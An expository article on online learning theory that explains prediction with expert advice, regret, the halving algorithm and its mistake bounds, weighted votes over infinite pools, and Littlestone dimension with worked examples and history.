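# Prediction with expert advice: the halving algorithm, mistake bounds and minimax regret

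## The game: experts, an adversary, mistakes and regret

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in online learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns as it predicts, with no separate training phase. A learner guesses a sequence of yes-or-no outcomes. Before each guess it receives the predictions of $N$ experts, and afterwards it finds out the outcome. An expert can be any source of predictions, such as a weather forecaster, a fixed formula, a trained model or another learning algorithm. At the start the learner doesn't know which experts are any good. The theory studies how much worse the learner can do because of this, and its typical result is a guarantee that holds for every possible sequence of outcomes. If one of the experts is never wrong, for instance, the learner can limit itself to at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes. If all of them err, a randomised learner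 can still keep its total loss over $T$ rounds within an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$ of the best expert's.

### One round

*How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) presents the problem as a daily rain forecast. Every morning the forecasters give their predictions, then the learner makes its own, and by evening it has either rained or not. With 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, round $t$ runs as follows.

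1. The experts give their predictions $x_{t,1},\dots,x_{t,N}$, each of them 0 or 1.
2. The learner names a number $p_t$ between 0 and 1.
3. The adversary reveals the outcome $y_t$, which is 0 or 1. The learner's loss for the round is $|p_t-y_t|$, and expert $i$'s loss is $|x_{t,i}-y_t|$.

The number $p_t$ is the probability that the learner says 1. Suppose it is 0.7. If it rains, the learner is wrong with probability 0.3, which is $|0.7-1|$; if the day stays dry, it is wrong with probability 0.7, which is $|0.7-0|$. So the loss is the probability of a mistake, and the sum of the losses is the expected number of mistakes. A learner that only ever names 0 or 1 is called deterministic, and its total loss is the number of mistakes it makes. A learner that may also name values in between is called randomised.

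The adversary chooses the advice and the outcomes, and the theory assumes that it makes things as bad as possible for the learner. A bound that holds in this worst case also holds when nobody is choosing the outcomes to hurt the learner. The adversary has a good deal of power because it picks $y_t$ after seeing $p_t$, but it does not see the coin toss by which a randomised learner turns $p_t$ into a guess. If it could see the toss, randomising would give the learner no advantage. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) states the same rule about what the adversary sees.

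### Five rounds by hand

Suppose there are three experts, A, B and C, and two simple learners. The majority learner predicts whatever most of the experts predict. The averaging learner sets $p$ to the fraction of experts who predict 1, which is equivalent to copying the prediction of an expert picked at random.

| Round | A | B | C | Outcome | Majority says | Loss | Averaging $p$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
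| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Total loss | 1 | 4 | 3 | | | 3 | | 8/3 |

One way to score a learner is to count its mistakes. The majority learner makes 3. The averaging learner makes 8/3 in expectation, which is the average of the experts' totals of 1, 4 and 3.

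The other score is regret: the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert in hindsight,

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}|p_t-y_t|\;-\;\min_{1\le i\le N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|x_{t,i}-y_t| .$$

The best expert here is A, with one mistake, so the majority learner has regret 2 and the averaging learner has regret 5/3. A third learner that ignored the experts and predicted $p=1/2$ every time would lose 5/2 on any five outcomes, so its regret here would be 3/2. Unsurprisingly, it beats the other two, since neither of them uses the experts' past records. Both give B the same weight in round 5 as in round 1, although B has by then been wrong four times in a row.

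Regret compares the learner with the single expert who has made the fewest mistakes by the end of the game. The leader can change along the way. In the example, C is ahead after round 1, A and C are level after round 2, and A leads alone from round 3. Some expert was right in each of the five rounds, so a forecaster who switched between experts with perfect hindsight would have made no mistakes. Regret does not measure the learner against that forecaster.

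The number of rounds $T$ is the horizon, and $k$ is the number of mistakes the best expert makes, here $k=1$. If the first outcome had been 1 instead of 0, A would have been right on every round. A sequence with $k=0$ is called realizable, and on it regret equals total loss (2 for the majority learner). In the agnostic case, no expert has to be right on every round. Filmus and colleagues call the intermediate case, where the best expert is guaranteed to make at most $k$ mistakes, the $k$-realizable setting. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, call the best expert's mistakes "anomalies" in the data.

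### Why the score has to be relative

A statistician would ordinarily assume that the rainy days come from some distribution, perhaps an unknown one, and judge a forecaster by its expected error, or risk, under that distribution. The theory of expert advice makes no such assumption. The outcomes may follow a pattern, drift, respond to the forecasts or be arbitrary, so the theory's guarantees hold even when a probabilistic model would be wrong. But as Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point out in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, risk has no meaning without a probabilistic model, so the goal of prediction needs a new definition.

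Total loss in the worst case will not serve as that definition. Against a deterministic learner the adversary reads $p_t$ and announces the opposite, and after $T$ rounds the learner has made $T$ mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz (2008), in *Online Prediction*, opens the case for randomness with this observation. Randomising helps, though only by half. Let the adversary choose each outcome by tossing a fair coin. Whatever $p_t$ is, the expected loss is

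$$\tfrac12\,|p_t-0|+\tfrac12\,|p_t-1|=\tfrac12 ,$$

so every learner loses $T/2$ on average, and on at least one sequence it must lose that much. The learner that always names 1/2 never loses more. By the standard of worst-case total loss that learner is therefore optimal, and it pays no attention to the experts. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call such a naive worst-case analysis "fruitless".

One remedy is to require the outcomes to agree with some expert on every round. The adversary then cannot contradict the learner forever, because each contradiction rules out experts who could still have been perfect. Counting mistakes then makes sense, and the total can stay finite however long the game lasts. The other remedy leaves the adversary free and changes the score to regret. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give the reason to expect that this can work. Most sequences look random to the learner and,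 if there are not too many experts, to the experts as well, so nobody gets far ahead on them. The learner is in danger on sequences with a structure that one expert exploits, and there it has to notice quickly which expert is doing well.

An adversary can force any deterministic learner's regret to grow linearly with the number of rounds $T$. Take two experts, one who always says 0 and one who always says 1. On any sequence, one of them is right on at least half the rounds. An adversary who contradicts the learner every time makes it lose $T$, while the better expert loses at most $T/2$, so the regret is at least $T/2$. Filmus and colleagues credit this argument to Thomas Cover's work of 1965. A learner must therefore randomise for its regret per round to shrink towards zero, at least in the agnostic case. Determinism is much less of a disadvantage in the realizable case, and most of the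 early theory is about deterministic learners in that setting.

### Mistake bounds and the minimax value

A mistake bound is a limit on the learner's number of mistakes that holds for every allowed sequence. This form of the definition goes back to Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988), where the adversary chooses both the examples and their order. Littlestone points out that, because of this freedom, the bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not when it makes them. An adversary can repeat one easy case a million times before presenting the hard ones.

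The best possible bound is a property of the game, and it has the same form for both scores. For every learner, find the sequence that hurts it most; then take the learner for which this worst result is smallest. For regret over $T$ rounds this gives the minimax value

$$V_{N,T}=\inf_{\text{learners}}\;\sup_{\text{sequences}}\;R_T ,$$

where the supremum runs over all advice and all outcomes of length $T$. For mistakes, replace $R_T$ with the learner's total loss and let the supremum run over the sequences, of any length, on which some expert makes at most $k$ mistakes. A learner here is a rule that turns the history and the current advice into a number $p_t$. Since the adversary can work through such a rule in advance, fixing the whole sequence beforehand loses it nothing, and a supremum over fixed sequences already covers an opponent who reacts from round to round.

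In the smallest case, there are two experts and one round. If the experts disagree, one of them will be right, so the best expert's loss is 0. If the learner predicts $p$, the adversary picks the worse outcome and the regret is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, which is smallest at $p=1/2$. Predicting 1/2 also keeps the regret to at most 1/2 if the experts agree. Hence $V_{2,1}=1/2$, whereas a deterministic learner can be forced to a regret of 1.

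The adversary can guarantee the same value: if it chooses the outcome by tossing a fair coin, every learner has expected regret 1/2. The two sides' guarantees match in general because regret is linear in the mixture of strategies that each player uses. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (2014) uses this linearity and the minimax theorem to derive an optimal learner and an optimal adversary that are best responses to each other, a Nash equilibrium. In proofs, an algorithm's worst-case guarantee bounds the value from above, and the expected regret that a single randomised adversary forces on every learner bounds it from below, so the game is solved when the two bounds are equal.

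That work's version of the game has no outcomes and no $p$. In each round the adversary assigns every expert a gain between 0 and 1, the learner chooses an expert to follow, and regret is the best expert's total gain minus the learner's. The adversary does just as well using only gains of 0 and 1, which amounts to declaring each expert right or wrong. A proper learner must follow some expert from the pool each round, possibly one drawn at random. The averaging learner is proper, but the learner that always names 1/2 is not, because it hedges even when all the experts agree. The distinction matters for exact values. Filmus and colleagues report that proper learners are inherently suboptimal for predicting a binary outcome, even if one expert is perfect.

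### Experts are hypotheses

Much of the theory uses hypothesis classes in place of experts. A hypothesis class $H$ is a set of functions from a domain $X$ to the labels 0 and 1. In each round the adversary presents a point $x \in X$, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the label. A sequence of labeled points is realizable by $H$ if some function in $H$ gives every label correctly.

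A finite class $\{h_1,\dots,h_N\}$ becomes a pool of experts if expert $i$ predicts $h_i(x)$ on each point $x$. Littlestone and Warmuth build their pools this way and note that the predictions of such experts do not depend on the labels.

The other direction is less obvious, because real experts may learn, change their minds, watch each other or have private information. We can handle this by treating the advice itself as the point. The domain is $\{0,1\}^N$, the set of all possible lists of $N$ predictions, and the function $h_i$ returns the $i$-th entry, $h_i(x_1,\dots,x_N)=x_i$. If three experts say 1, 0 and 1 in some round, the adversary has presented the point $(1,0,1)$, on which $h_1$ and $h_3$ predict 1 and $h_2$ predicts 0. The bounds hold for every sequence of points, so they hold however the experts form their predictions, even if they collude. Filmus and colleagues call this set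 of $N$ coordinate functions the universal hypothesis class and get their results on expert advice as a special case of results on classes. Littlestone had already used the five coordinate functions on $\{0,1\}^5$ in 1988, as the example of a class on which an adversary can force two mistakes.

The translation also shows that, among all classes of $N$ functions, the coordinate functions are the hardest to learn. With free experts, the adversary may present any of the $2^N$ lists of advice. With a particular class, it may present only the lists $(h_1(x),\dots,h_N(x))$ that some point $x$ produces, and there may be few of these. Littlestone gives an extreme case, the class of functions that are 1 at a single point of $\{0,1\}^n$ and 0 everywhere else, so that at most one expert predicts 1 in any round. With $n=10$ there are 1,024 functions, and the general bound for that many experts is 10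 mistakes. But a learner that predicts 0 until the answer turns out to be 1 makes at most one mistake, because the point where this happens identifies the function.

In practice the experts are often algorithms. Littlestone and Warmuth consider someone who has several prediction methods, or one method with a parameter that is hard to set, and does not know which version suits the data. A master algorithm uses these versions as its experts and is guaranteed not to make many more mistakes than the best one.

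### Origins

The study of regret came first, from game theory and statistics. In 1957 James Hannan published a strategy for repeated games in which the player responds at each stage to a smoothed record of the opponent's past moves. The player's average loss ends up close to that of the best fixed move in hindsight. Few people noticed the work. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, attribute this partly to his cryptic writing and date its rediscovery by computer scientists to the 1990s. Cover solved the game with two experts exactly in 1965, but exact strategies for more experts were not found for another fifty years, as Calder and Drenska (2026) recount in *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE*. The study of mistake bounds began separately, in computer science. In 1988 Littlestone gave the optimal bound for deterministic learners on any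 finite class, in a model that he traced to Barzdin and Freivald in 1972. Around 1990 Volodya Vovk, and separately Littlestone and Warmuth, dropped the assumption that one expert is perfect and gave each expert a weight that shrinks with its errors. In 1997 Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues applied such weights to regret and found the first precise bounds on the gap between a learner and its best expert.

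## The halving algorithm

The majority learner in the five-round example kept counting expert B's vote after B had been wrong four times in a row. In the realizable case, where some expert is never wrong, the learner can ignore B after its first error, because that error proves B is not a perfect expert. The halving algorithm therefore takes a majority vote in each round among only the experts that have never erred.

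### The algorithm and its bound

Let $S_t$ be the version space at the start of round $t$, meaning the set of experts that have been right in every earlier round. $S_1$ is therefore the whole pool.

1. It predicts whatever the majority of the experts in $S_t$ predict, and breaks a tie either way.
2. Once it sees the outcome, it deletes from $S_t$ every expert that predicted the opposite. The rest form $S_{t+1}$.

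If one of the $N$ experts is right on every round, this learner makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes. To see why, suppose it errs in round $t$. At least half of $S_t$ voted for the wrong value, and the learner deletes all of them, so $|S_{t+1}|\le |S_t|/2$. In the other rounds the set may shrink but never grows. After $M$ mistakes at most $N/2^M$ experts remain. The perfect expert is always among them, so

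$$1\le \frac{N}{2^M},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad M\le\log_2 N .$$

Because $M$ is a whole number, the bound can be rounded down to $\lfloor\log_2 N\rfloor$. The proof does not depend on the number of rounds, so the bound holds for any horizon, including an infinite one.

Littlestone points out that the same proof covers a version that deletes experts only after rounds in which the learner was wrong. The proof also works for outcomes with more than two possible values if the learner predicts the value with the most votes. When that value is wrong, the experts who were right cannot outnumber those who voted for it, so they make up at most half of the version space.

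### A run with eight experts

With eight experts the bound is 3. In the run below the learner reaches it, breaking every tie in favour of 0.

| Round | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Prediction | Outcome | Experts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (tie) | 1 | E, F, G, H |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (tie) | 1 | G, H |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (tie) | 1 | H |
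| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | H |

In round 4, seven experts predict 1, but the learner has already deleted all of them. It follows H and predicts correctly in this round and every later one.

Three mistakes are possible here only because every wrong vote was an exact tie. If, before its first mistake, the learner had eliminated one expert in a round it predicted correctly, seven would have remained. The first mistake would then have left at most three experts and the second at most one, so the learner would have made at most two mistakes.

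H is also the perfect expert that leads this learner to make the most mistakes. If A were perfect instead, every tie would break the right way and the learner would make no mistakes. The average over the eight possible perfect experts is 1.5 mistakes. Podnieks (1981), in the Russian paper *Прогнозирование следующего значения функции* ("Predicting the next value of a function"), proved that in general the vote makes at most $\tfrac12\log_2 N$ mistakes, averaged over which of the $N$ experts is perfect. He also constructed pools on which every deterministic learner averages at least $\tfrac12\log_2 N-1$ mistakes.

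### Why no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer

The first three rows of the table contain every pattern of three bits, one in each expert's column, so an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make three mistakes. In general, let $N=2^m$ and give each expert a different word of $m$ bits as its predictions for the first $m$ rounds. In each of these rounds the adversary waits for the learner's prediction and announces the opposite, so the learner makes $m$ mistakes. The $m$ outcomes form a word of $m$ bits, and the expert with that word has been right in every round.

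Knowing the whole table of advice beforehand doesn't help the learner, because it still doesn't know which column will turn out to be the right one. If $N$ is not a power of two, the adversary uses $2^m$ experts, where $2^m$ is the largest power of two below $N$, and has the remaining experts copy one of these. So when the adversary may choose the advice freely, the best mistake bound for a deterministic learner is exactly $\lfloor\log_2 N\rfloor$, and the halving algorithm attains it.

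The mistake bound gives no guarantee if the learner ensures a perfect expert by inventing $2^T$ experts, one for every possible sequence of $T$ outcomes. As the lecture notes *Learning from Experts* point out, the bound is then $T$, the total number of predictions.

For some hypothesis classes $H$, the optimal mistake bound is below $\log_2|H|$. The adversary's strategy requires $m$ points on which the functions in $H$ produce all $2^m$ patterns of labels. The largest such $m$ is the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, and Schapire and Mao (2013), in *Theoretical Machine Learning*, use the same argument to show that the optimal mistake bound lies between this dimension and $\log_2|H|$. The gap between the two can be large, and the optimum can fall at either end or inside. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, give examples from the number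 line. For threshold functions, which change from 0 to 1 at a single cut point, the adversary can force the full $\lfloor\log_2|H|\rfloor$ mistakes, although the VC dimension is only 1. For intervals it often cannot. There are 37 intervals on eight points, counting the empty one, so halving guarantees at most 5 mistakes, but the optimum is 4. On some classes the halving algorithm makes more mistakes than the best learner would.

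### Following one survivor

A simpler learner would pick one expert that has not yet erred, follow it until it errs, and then switch to another such expert. Each mistake removes at least one expert, so the learner makes at most $N-1$ mistakes. The adversary knows which expert the learner will follow, so it can force all $N-1$ by making only that expert wrong in each round until only the perfect expert remains. With a million experts, this learner can make 999,999 mistakes, whereas halving makes at most 19.

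In a sense, the halving algorithm also follows an expert. Harvey (2018), in *Machine Learning Theory*, describes it as a learner that finds the majority prediction and then follows an expert who made it. This makes it a proper learner by the definition given earlier, but it still works because it chooses which expert to follow after hearing the advice.

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied the effect of restricting the learner to candidate functions. Her learner proposes a complete function and, if it is wrong, receives a point where it fails. If the $N$ candidates are single-point functions, as in Littlestone's example, and the learner may propose only candidates, the adversary can answer every proposal with the point where the proposed function is 1. This eliminates only one candidate, so the learner may need $N-1$ proposals. If the learner may propose any function,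 it can propose the majority vote of the surviving candidates, and about $\log_2 N$ proposals are enough for any class. For the single-point functions, the majority vote is the function that is 0 everywhere, which is not a candidate.

The learner has to poll every surviving expert. This is easy with a thousand experts but infeasible with $2^{100}$ hypotheses, unless the class has a structure that gives the result of the vote without a count. Angluin found such a structure in formulas that join clauses by "and", where each clause is an "or" of at most $k$ variables or negated variables. To run the lazy version of halving on this class, the learner starts with all possible clauses and predicts 1 only if the point satisfies every clause still on its list. When it wrongly predicts 0, it removes the clauses that the point violated. The surviving formulas are always all the "and"s that can be built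 from the remaining clauses. If a point violates one of these clauses, at least half of the formulas contain it and vote 0, so the learner's rule agrees with the majority. The learner keeps a list of at most $(2n+1)^k$ clauses for $n$ variables and never writes down the formulas.

There is no such shortcut in general. According to *Computational complexity of prediction strategies* (Podnieks, 1977), learners with the logarithmic guarantee can need time of order $2^{2^{cm}}$, for some constant $c$, to compute their $m$-th prediction.

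### Prior weights and infinite pools

So far all experts count equally. A learner that has reason to trust some more than others can give expert $i$ a positive weight $w_i$, with all the weights adding up to 1. It predicts the value that has more surviving weight behind it and deletes experts exactly as before. If expert $i$ turns out to be perfect, the learner makes at most

$$\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}$$

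mistakes. The proof tracks the total weight $W$ of the surviving experts. At the start $W=1$. Whenever the learner errs, at least half of the surviving weight was on the wrong value, so $W$ falls to half or less. After $M$ mistakes $W\le 2^{-M}$. Expert $i$ is still there, so $W\ge w_i$, and therefore $w_i\le 2^{-M}$, which is the bound. Equal weights of $1/N$ give back $\log_2 N$.

The weights look like probabilities, but the mistake bound holds on every sequence, even if the weights are inaccurate. The bound is larger if the learner gave the perfect expert a small weight.

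The proof needs only positive weights that add up to 1, and infinitely many weights can do that. The method therefore works even for a countably infinite pool, one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, where $\log_2 N$ would be infinite. The bound then depends on which expert is perfect, and no single number bounds the mistakes for the whole pool.

Suppose expert $i$ has weight $2^{-i}$, so that the bound is $i$ mistakes if expert $i$ is perfect. Let expert 3 be perfect. In round 1, expert 1 predicts 1 and all the others predict 0. Each side has weight 1/2, the learner sides with expert 1, and the outcome is 0. In round 2, expert 2 predicts 1 and all the later experts predict 0. Each side has weight 1/4, and the learner errs again by siding with expert 2. In round 3, expert 3 predicts 1 and all the later experts predict 0, with weight 1/8 on each side. If the learner sides with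 the later experts, it makes its third mistake and only expert 3 remains.

These weights are a poor choice. Each expert weighs as much as all the later ones put together, so the first survivor always wins the vote or ties it. If ties go to the lower number, the learner always follows the first survivor and can make $i-1$ mistakes when expert $i$ is the first perfect one. Weights that fall more slowly do much better when the first perfect expert is far down the list. For example, the weights $1/(i(i+1))$, which are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, also add up to 1.

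| Perfect expert | Bound with weights $2^{-i}$ | Bound with weights $1/(i(i+1))$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 39 |

The second column of bounds grows like $2\log_2 i$. *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions*, by Freivalds, Bārzdiņš and Podnieks, uses weights that fall more slowly and lowers the bound to $\log_2 i+\log_2\log_2 i$ plus smaller terms of the same kind. Weights proportional to $1/i$ would remove the extra terms, but their sum is infinite. The extra terms are unavoidable. The survey describes a list of functions on which every learner, for infinitely many $n$, makes more than $\log_2 n+\log_2\log_2 n$ mistakes on some function among the first $n$.

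A computer cannot add up infinitely many weights exactly, so the survey's version of the algorithm computes the totals approximately and increases the precision after each mistake. This adds at most one mistake to the bound.

### Who stated it first

Both the plain vote and the weighted one go back to two Latvian computer scientists, Jānis Bārzdiņš and Rūsiņš Freivalds, whose names usually appear as Barzdin and Freivald in the English literature. *On the prediction of general recursive functions* (Bārzdiņš and Freivald, 1972) is a four-page note in Russian that Andrei Kolmogorov presented to the Soviet Academy's *Doklady*. It considers how to predict the next value of an unknown computable function from a known infinite list. The survey by Freivalds and his colleagues credits the weighted vote and its bound to this note and a longer paper of 1974. Podnieks's 1981 paper cites the same two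 papers and credits the plain majority vote among $n$ functions, with its bound of $\lfloor\log_2 n\rfloor$ errors, to Bārzdiņš.

Angluin described the majority-vote algorithm for a finite class in 1988 and called her result a special case of Barzdin and Freivald's 1972 work. Littlestone's 1988 paper introduced the name "halving algorithm" and stated the bound as a mistake bound. He did not claim to have originated the idea, which he found "in various forms" in Barzdin and Freivald, in Tom Mitchell's 1982 work on version spaces, and in Angluin. Maass and Turán credit the online learning model to Barzdin and Freivald, Angluin, and Littlestone.

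### One wrong label

Everything above assumes that at least one expert never errs, and the algorithm has no way to handle the case where every expert errs. Suppose the same eight experts give the same advice, and H is still right about what happens in all four rounds, but someone records the outcome of round 2 as 0 when it was really 1.

| Round | Recorded outcome | Votes of the survivors | Prediction | Experts left |
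|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A, B, C, D: 0; E, F, G, H: 1 | 0 | E, F, G, H |
| 2 | 0 (wrong) | E, F: 0; G, H: 1 | 0 | E, F |
| 3 | 1 | E: 0; F: 1 | 0 | F |
| 4 | 0 | F: 1 | 1 | none |

The learner predicts correctly in round 2 but deletes H in that round, so its mistake count does not reflect the deletion. Two rounds later the pool is empty, and the algorithm as defined has no prediction to make. The version in *Learning from Experts* predicts 0 from that point on. If every later outcome is 1, it will be wrong in every later round, while H, which has made only one error, will be right every time. Littlestone and Warmuth note more generally that halving eventually eliminates every function in the pool if each one disagrees with the data at least once.

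On this run, the lazy version would have deleted no experts in round 2, because its prediction matched the recorded label, and it would still have had F and H after round 4. That is luck, however, because if the wrong label comes in a round where the learner's prediction differs from the label, and H's prediction does too, the learner deletes H.

A blunt repair is to start again with the full pool whenever it empties. Roth (2021), in *Polynomial Weights I and II*, calls this iterated halving. Every expert errs at least once between one restart and the next, so if the best expert makes $k$ mistakes there are at most $k$ restarts. Roth states a bound of $(k+1)\log_2 N$ mistakes, but this leaves out the mistake that can empty the pool. With two experts and $k=1$, for instance, the learner can err once when they disagree, again when the survivor fails, and a third time after the restart, whereas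 the formula gives 2. With those extra mistakes included, the bound is

$$(k+1)\lfloor\log_2 N\rfloor+k .$$

With 1,024 experts, each mistake by the best expert can therefore lead to 11 by the learner. Many of these are avoidable, because at every restart the learner discards what it has learned about how often each expert errs. It can keep that information by reducing an expert's weight after an error instead of deleting the expert.

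## The optimal mistake bound of a hypothesis class

When the adversary may choose the advice freely, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes than halving. On some hypothesis classes, a learner can guarantee fewer mistakes than halving does, because the adversary may only present points of the domain $X$. Littlestone's 1988 paper gives the optimal mistake bound for every finite class and a learner that attains it. The bound is the depth of a tree that describes the adversary's best strategy.

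### Mistake trees

The adversary's plan is a binary tree with a point of $X$ at each node. The adversary presents the point at the root, announces the opposite of the learner's prediction, moves to the left child if the announced label was 0 or to the right child if it was 1, and repeats. A deterministic learner makes a mistake at every node visited. In the realizable case, some hypothesis must agree with all the labels the adversary announces.

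A *mistake tree* of depth $k$ is a complete binary tree with $k$ levels of nodes and a point at each node. Each of its $2^k$ branches from top to bottom is a list of $k$ labeled points. The class $H$ *shatters* the tree if every branch agrees with some hypothesis in $H$. The *Littlestone dimension* $d$ of $H$ is the depth of the deepest mistake tree that $H$ shatters, or infinity if $H$ shatters trees of every depth. A class with a single hypothesis has dimension 0, because shattering even a one-node tree requires two hypotheses that disagree.

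Take the eight threshold functions on the points 1 to 7, where $h_a(x)=1$ if $x\ge a$ and $a$ runs from 1 to 8. The adversary first presents the point 4. The table shows the rest of its tree.

| Label at 4 | Next point | Its label | Last point | Label 0 leaves | Label 1 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 7 | $h_8$ | $h_7$ |
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 5 | $h_6$ | $h_5$ |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | $h_4$ | $h_3$ |
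| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | $h_2$ | $h_1$ |

Each of the eight branches has one function that fits it, so the class shatters a tree of depth 3. The adversary runs a binary search in which the learner always guesses the wrong half. In general, $2^n$ thresholds on $2^n-1$ points shatter a tree of depth $n$.

The lower bound in Littlestone's theorem follows from the definition of shattering. If $H$ shatters a tree of depth $d$, an adversary can force $d$ mistakes on any deterministic learner by starting at the root, giving each instance the label the learner did not predict, and moving to the corresponding child. Some hypothesis in $H$ agrees with all $d$ labels, so the sequence is realizable.

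### The Standard Optimal Algorithm

The other half requires a learner that makes at most $d$ mistakes. We write $L(V)$ for the Littlestone dimension of a set $V$ of hypotheses, with $L(\emptyset)=-1$. Like halving, Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm keeps the version space $V$. When a point $x$ arrives, the algorithm does the following.

1. It splits $V$ into $V_0$, the hypotheses that label $x$ with 0, and $V_1$, those that label it with 1.
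2. It predicts 1 if $L(V_1)>L(V_0)$, and 0 otherwise.
3. When it sees the label, it keeps the part of $V$ that agrees.

Every mistake lowers $L(V)$ by at least one. Let $L(V)=\ell$, and suppose that $V_0$ and $V_1$ both had dimension at least $\ell$. Each would then shatter a tree of depth $\ell$. Joining these trees under a new root labelled $x$, with the tree for $V_0$ on the left and the tree for $V_1$ on the right, would give a tree of depth $\ell+1$ that $V$ shatters, which contradicts $L(V)=\ell$. So at least one part has dimension below $\ell$. The learner predicts the label of the part with the larger dimension, so after a mistake it keeps the other part, whose dimension is at most $\ell-1$.

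The dimension starts at $d$ and can't fall below 0, because the perfect hypothesis always survives. So the learner makes at most $d$ mistakes, and by the first half of the theorem no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer. The proof doesn't use the size of $H$, so it also covers infinite classes as long as $d$ is finite. If $d$ is infinite, the adversary can force any number of mistakes, so the class has no mistake bound.

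The same argument gives a recursion for the dimension,

$$L(V)=\max_x\;\bigl(1+\min\{L(V_0),\,L(V_1)\}\bigr),$$

where $x$ runs over the points on which the hypotheses in $V$ disagree. The adversary looks for a point where both answers leave it with a hard problem.

Littlestone also shows that a learner can keep the same mistake bound while changing its prediction rule only after a mistake. This lets the theorem apply to Angluin's game of proposals and counterexamples, where the learner proposes its current rule and each counterexample is a mistake for that rule. A learner that may propose any function therefore needs at most $d+1$ proposals, the last of which is correct.

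The theorem applies to deterministic learners when the class contains a perfect hypothesis. For randomised learners, Filmus and colleagues proved a counterpart that uses the average length of a tree's branches instead of the minimum.

### Between the VC dimension and the logarithm

The Littlestone dimension always satisfies

$$\mathrm{VC}(H)\;\le\; d\;\le\;\log_2|H| .$$

Both inequalities follow from the theorem, since the optimal mistake bound lies between the VC dimension and $\log_2|H|$. The VC dimension is the depth of the deepest shattered tree in which all nodes at the same level have the same point. It is therefore the number of mistakes the adversary can force if it must fix its list of points in advance, whereas a general mistake tree lets it choose the next point after seeing the result of the last round. Schapire and Mao also place halving's worst-case number of mistakes between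 $d$ and $\log_2|H|$.

Both gaps can be infinite. The single-point functions have $d=1$, because only one of them is consistent with the data once a point is labeled 1. There are infinitely many of them on the natural numbers, so $\log_2|H|$ is infinite.

Thresholds on the interval $[0,1]$ have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension. The VC dimension is 1 because no threshold labels a point 1 and a larger point 0, so no pair of points shows all four patterns. The Littlestone dimension is infinite because an adversary can force a mistake in every round. It presents 1/2 and gives the label the learner did not predict. It then does the same with 1/4 if that label was 1, or 3/4 if it was 0, and keeps halving the interval of possible cut points. An interval remains after any number of rounds, so the adversary can always continue. The VC dimension controls how many examples a learner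 needs when the points come at random from a fixed distribution, so thresholds are easy to learn in that setting.

Restricting the cut points to rational numbers leaves $d$ infinite, because the binary search never runs out of rational numbers. But the rational thresholds are countable, so the weighted vote still makes a finite number of mistakes on each of them.

The classes with finite $d$ are also exactly those learnable under approximate differential privacy, as Lyu (2025) recounts in *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited*. This form of privacy guarantees that the learner's output barely depends on any one record in the data.

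### A class on which halving loses

Littlestone's example of a class where halving is not optimal has nine functions on eight points. The version below swaps his labels at $x$.

| Functions | $x$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $z_1,\dots,z_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | all 0 |
| $f_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | all 0 |
| $f_3$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | all 0 |
| $f_4$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | all 0 |
| $g_1,\dots,g_5$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | $g_i$ is 1 at $z_i$ only |

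Suppose the adversary presents $x$ first. Halving predicts 1, since five of the nine functions equal 1 at $x$. The adversary announces 0, which leaves $f_1$ to $f_4$. These produce every pattern of labels on $y_1$ and $y_2$, so the adversary can contradict the learner at both points, and halving makes three mistakes in total.

The Standard Optimal Algorithm predicts 0 at $x$ because the four $f$'s have dimension 2, while the five $g$'s have dimension 1. There are more $g$'s, but their dimension is lower because they are single-point functions on the $z$'s. If the label is 0, the learner has made no mistake yet and will make at most two. If the label is 1, it has made one mistake and will make at most one more.

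The label 1 leaves two functions at $y_1$ or $y_2$ and one function at any $z_i$. So whichever point the adversary presents first, one of the labels leaves a class of dimension at most 1. The recursion then gives $d\le 2$, and the points $y_1$ and $y_2$ show that $d=2$. The optimal rule differs from halving in that it measures how hard the surviving hypotheses still are to tell apart, rather than counting them.

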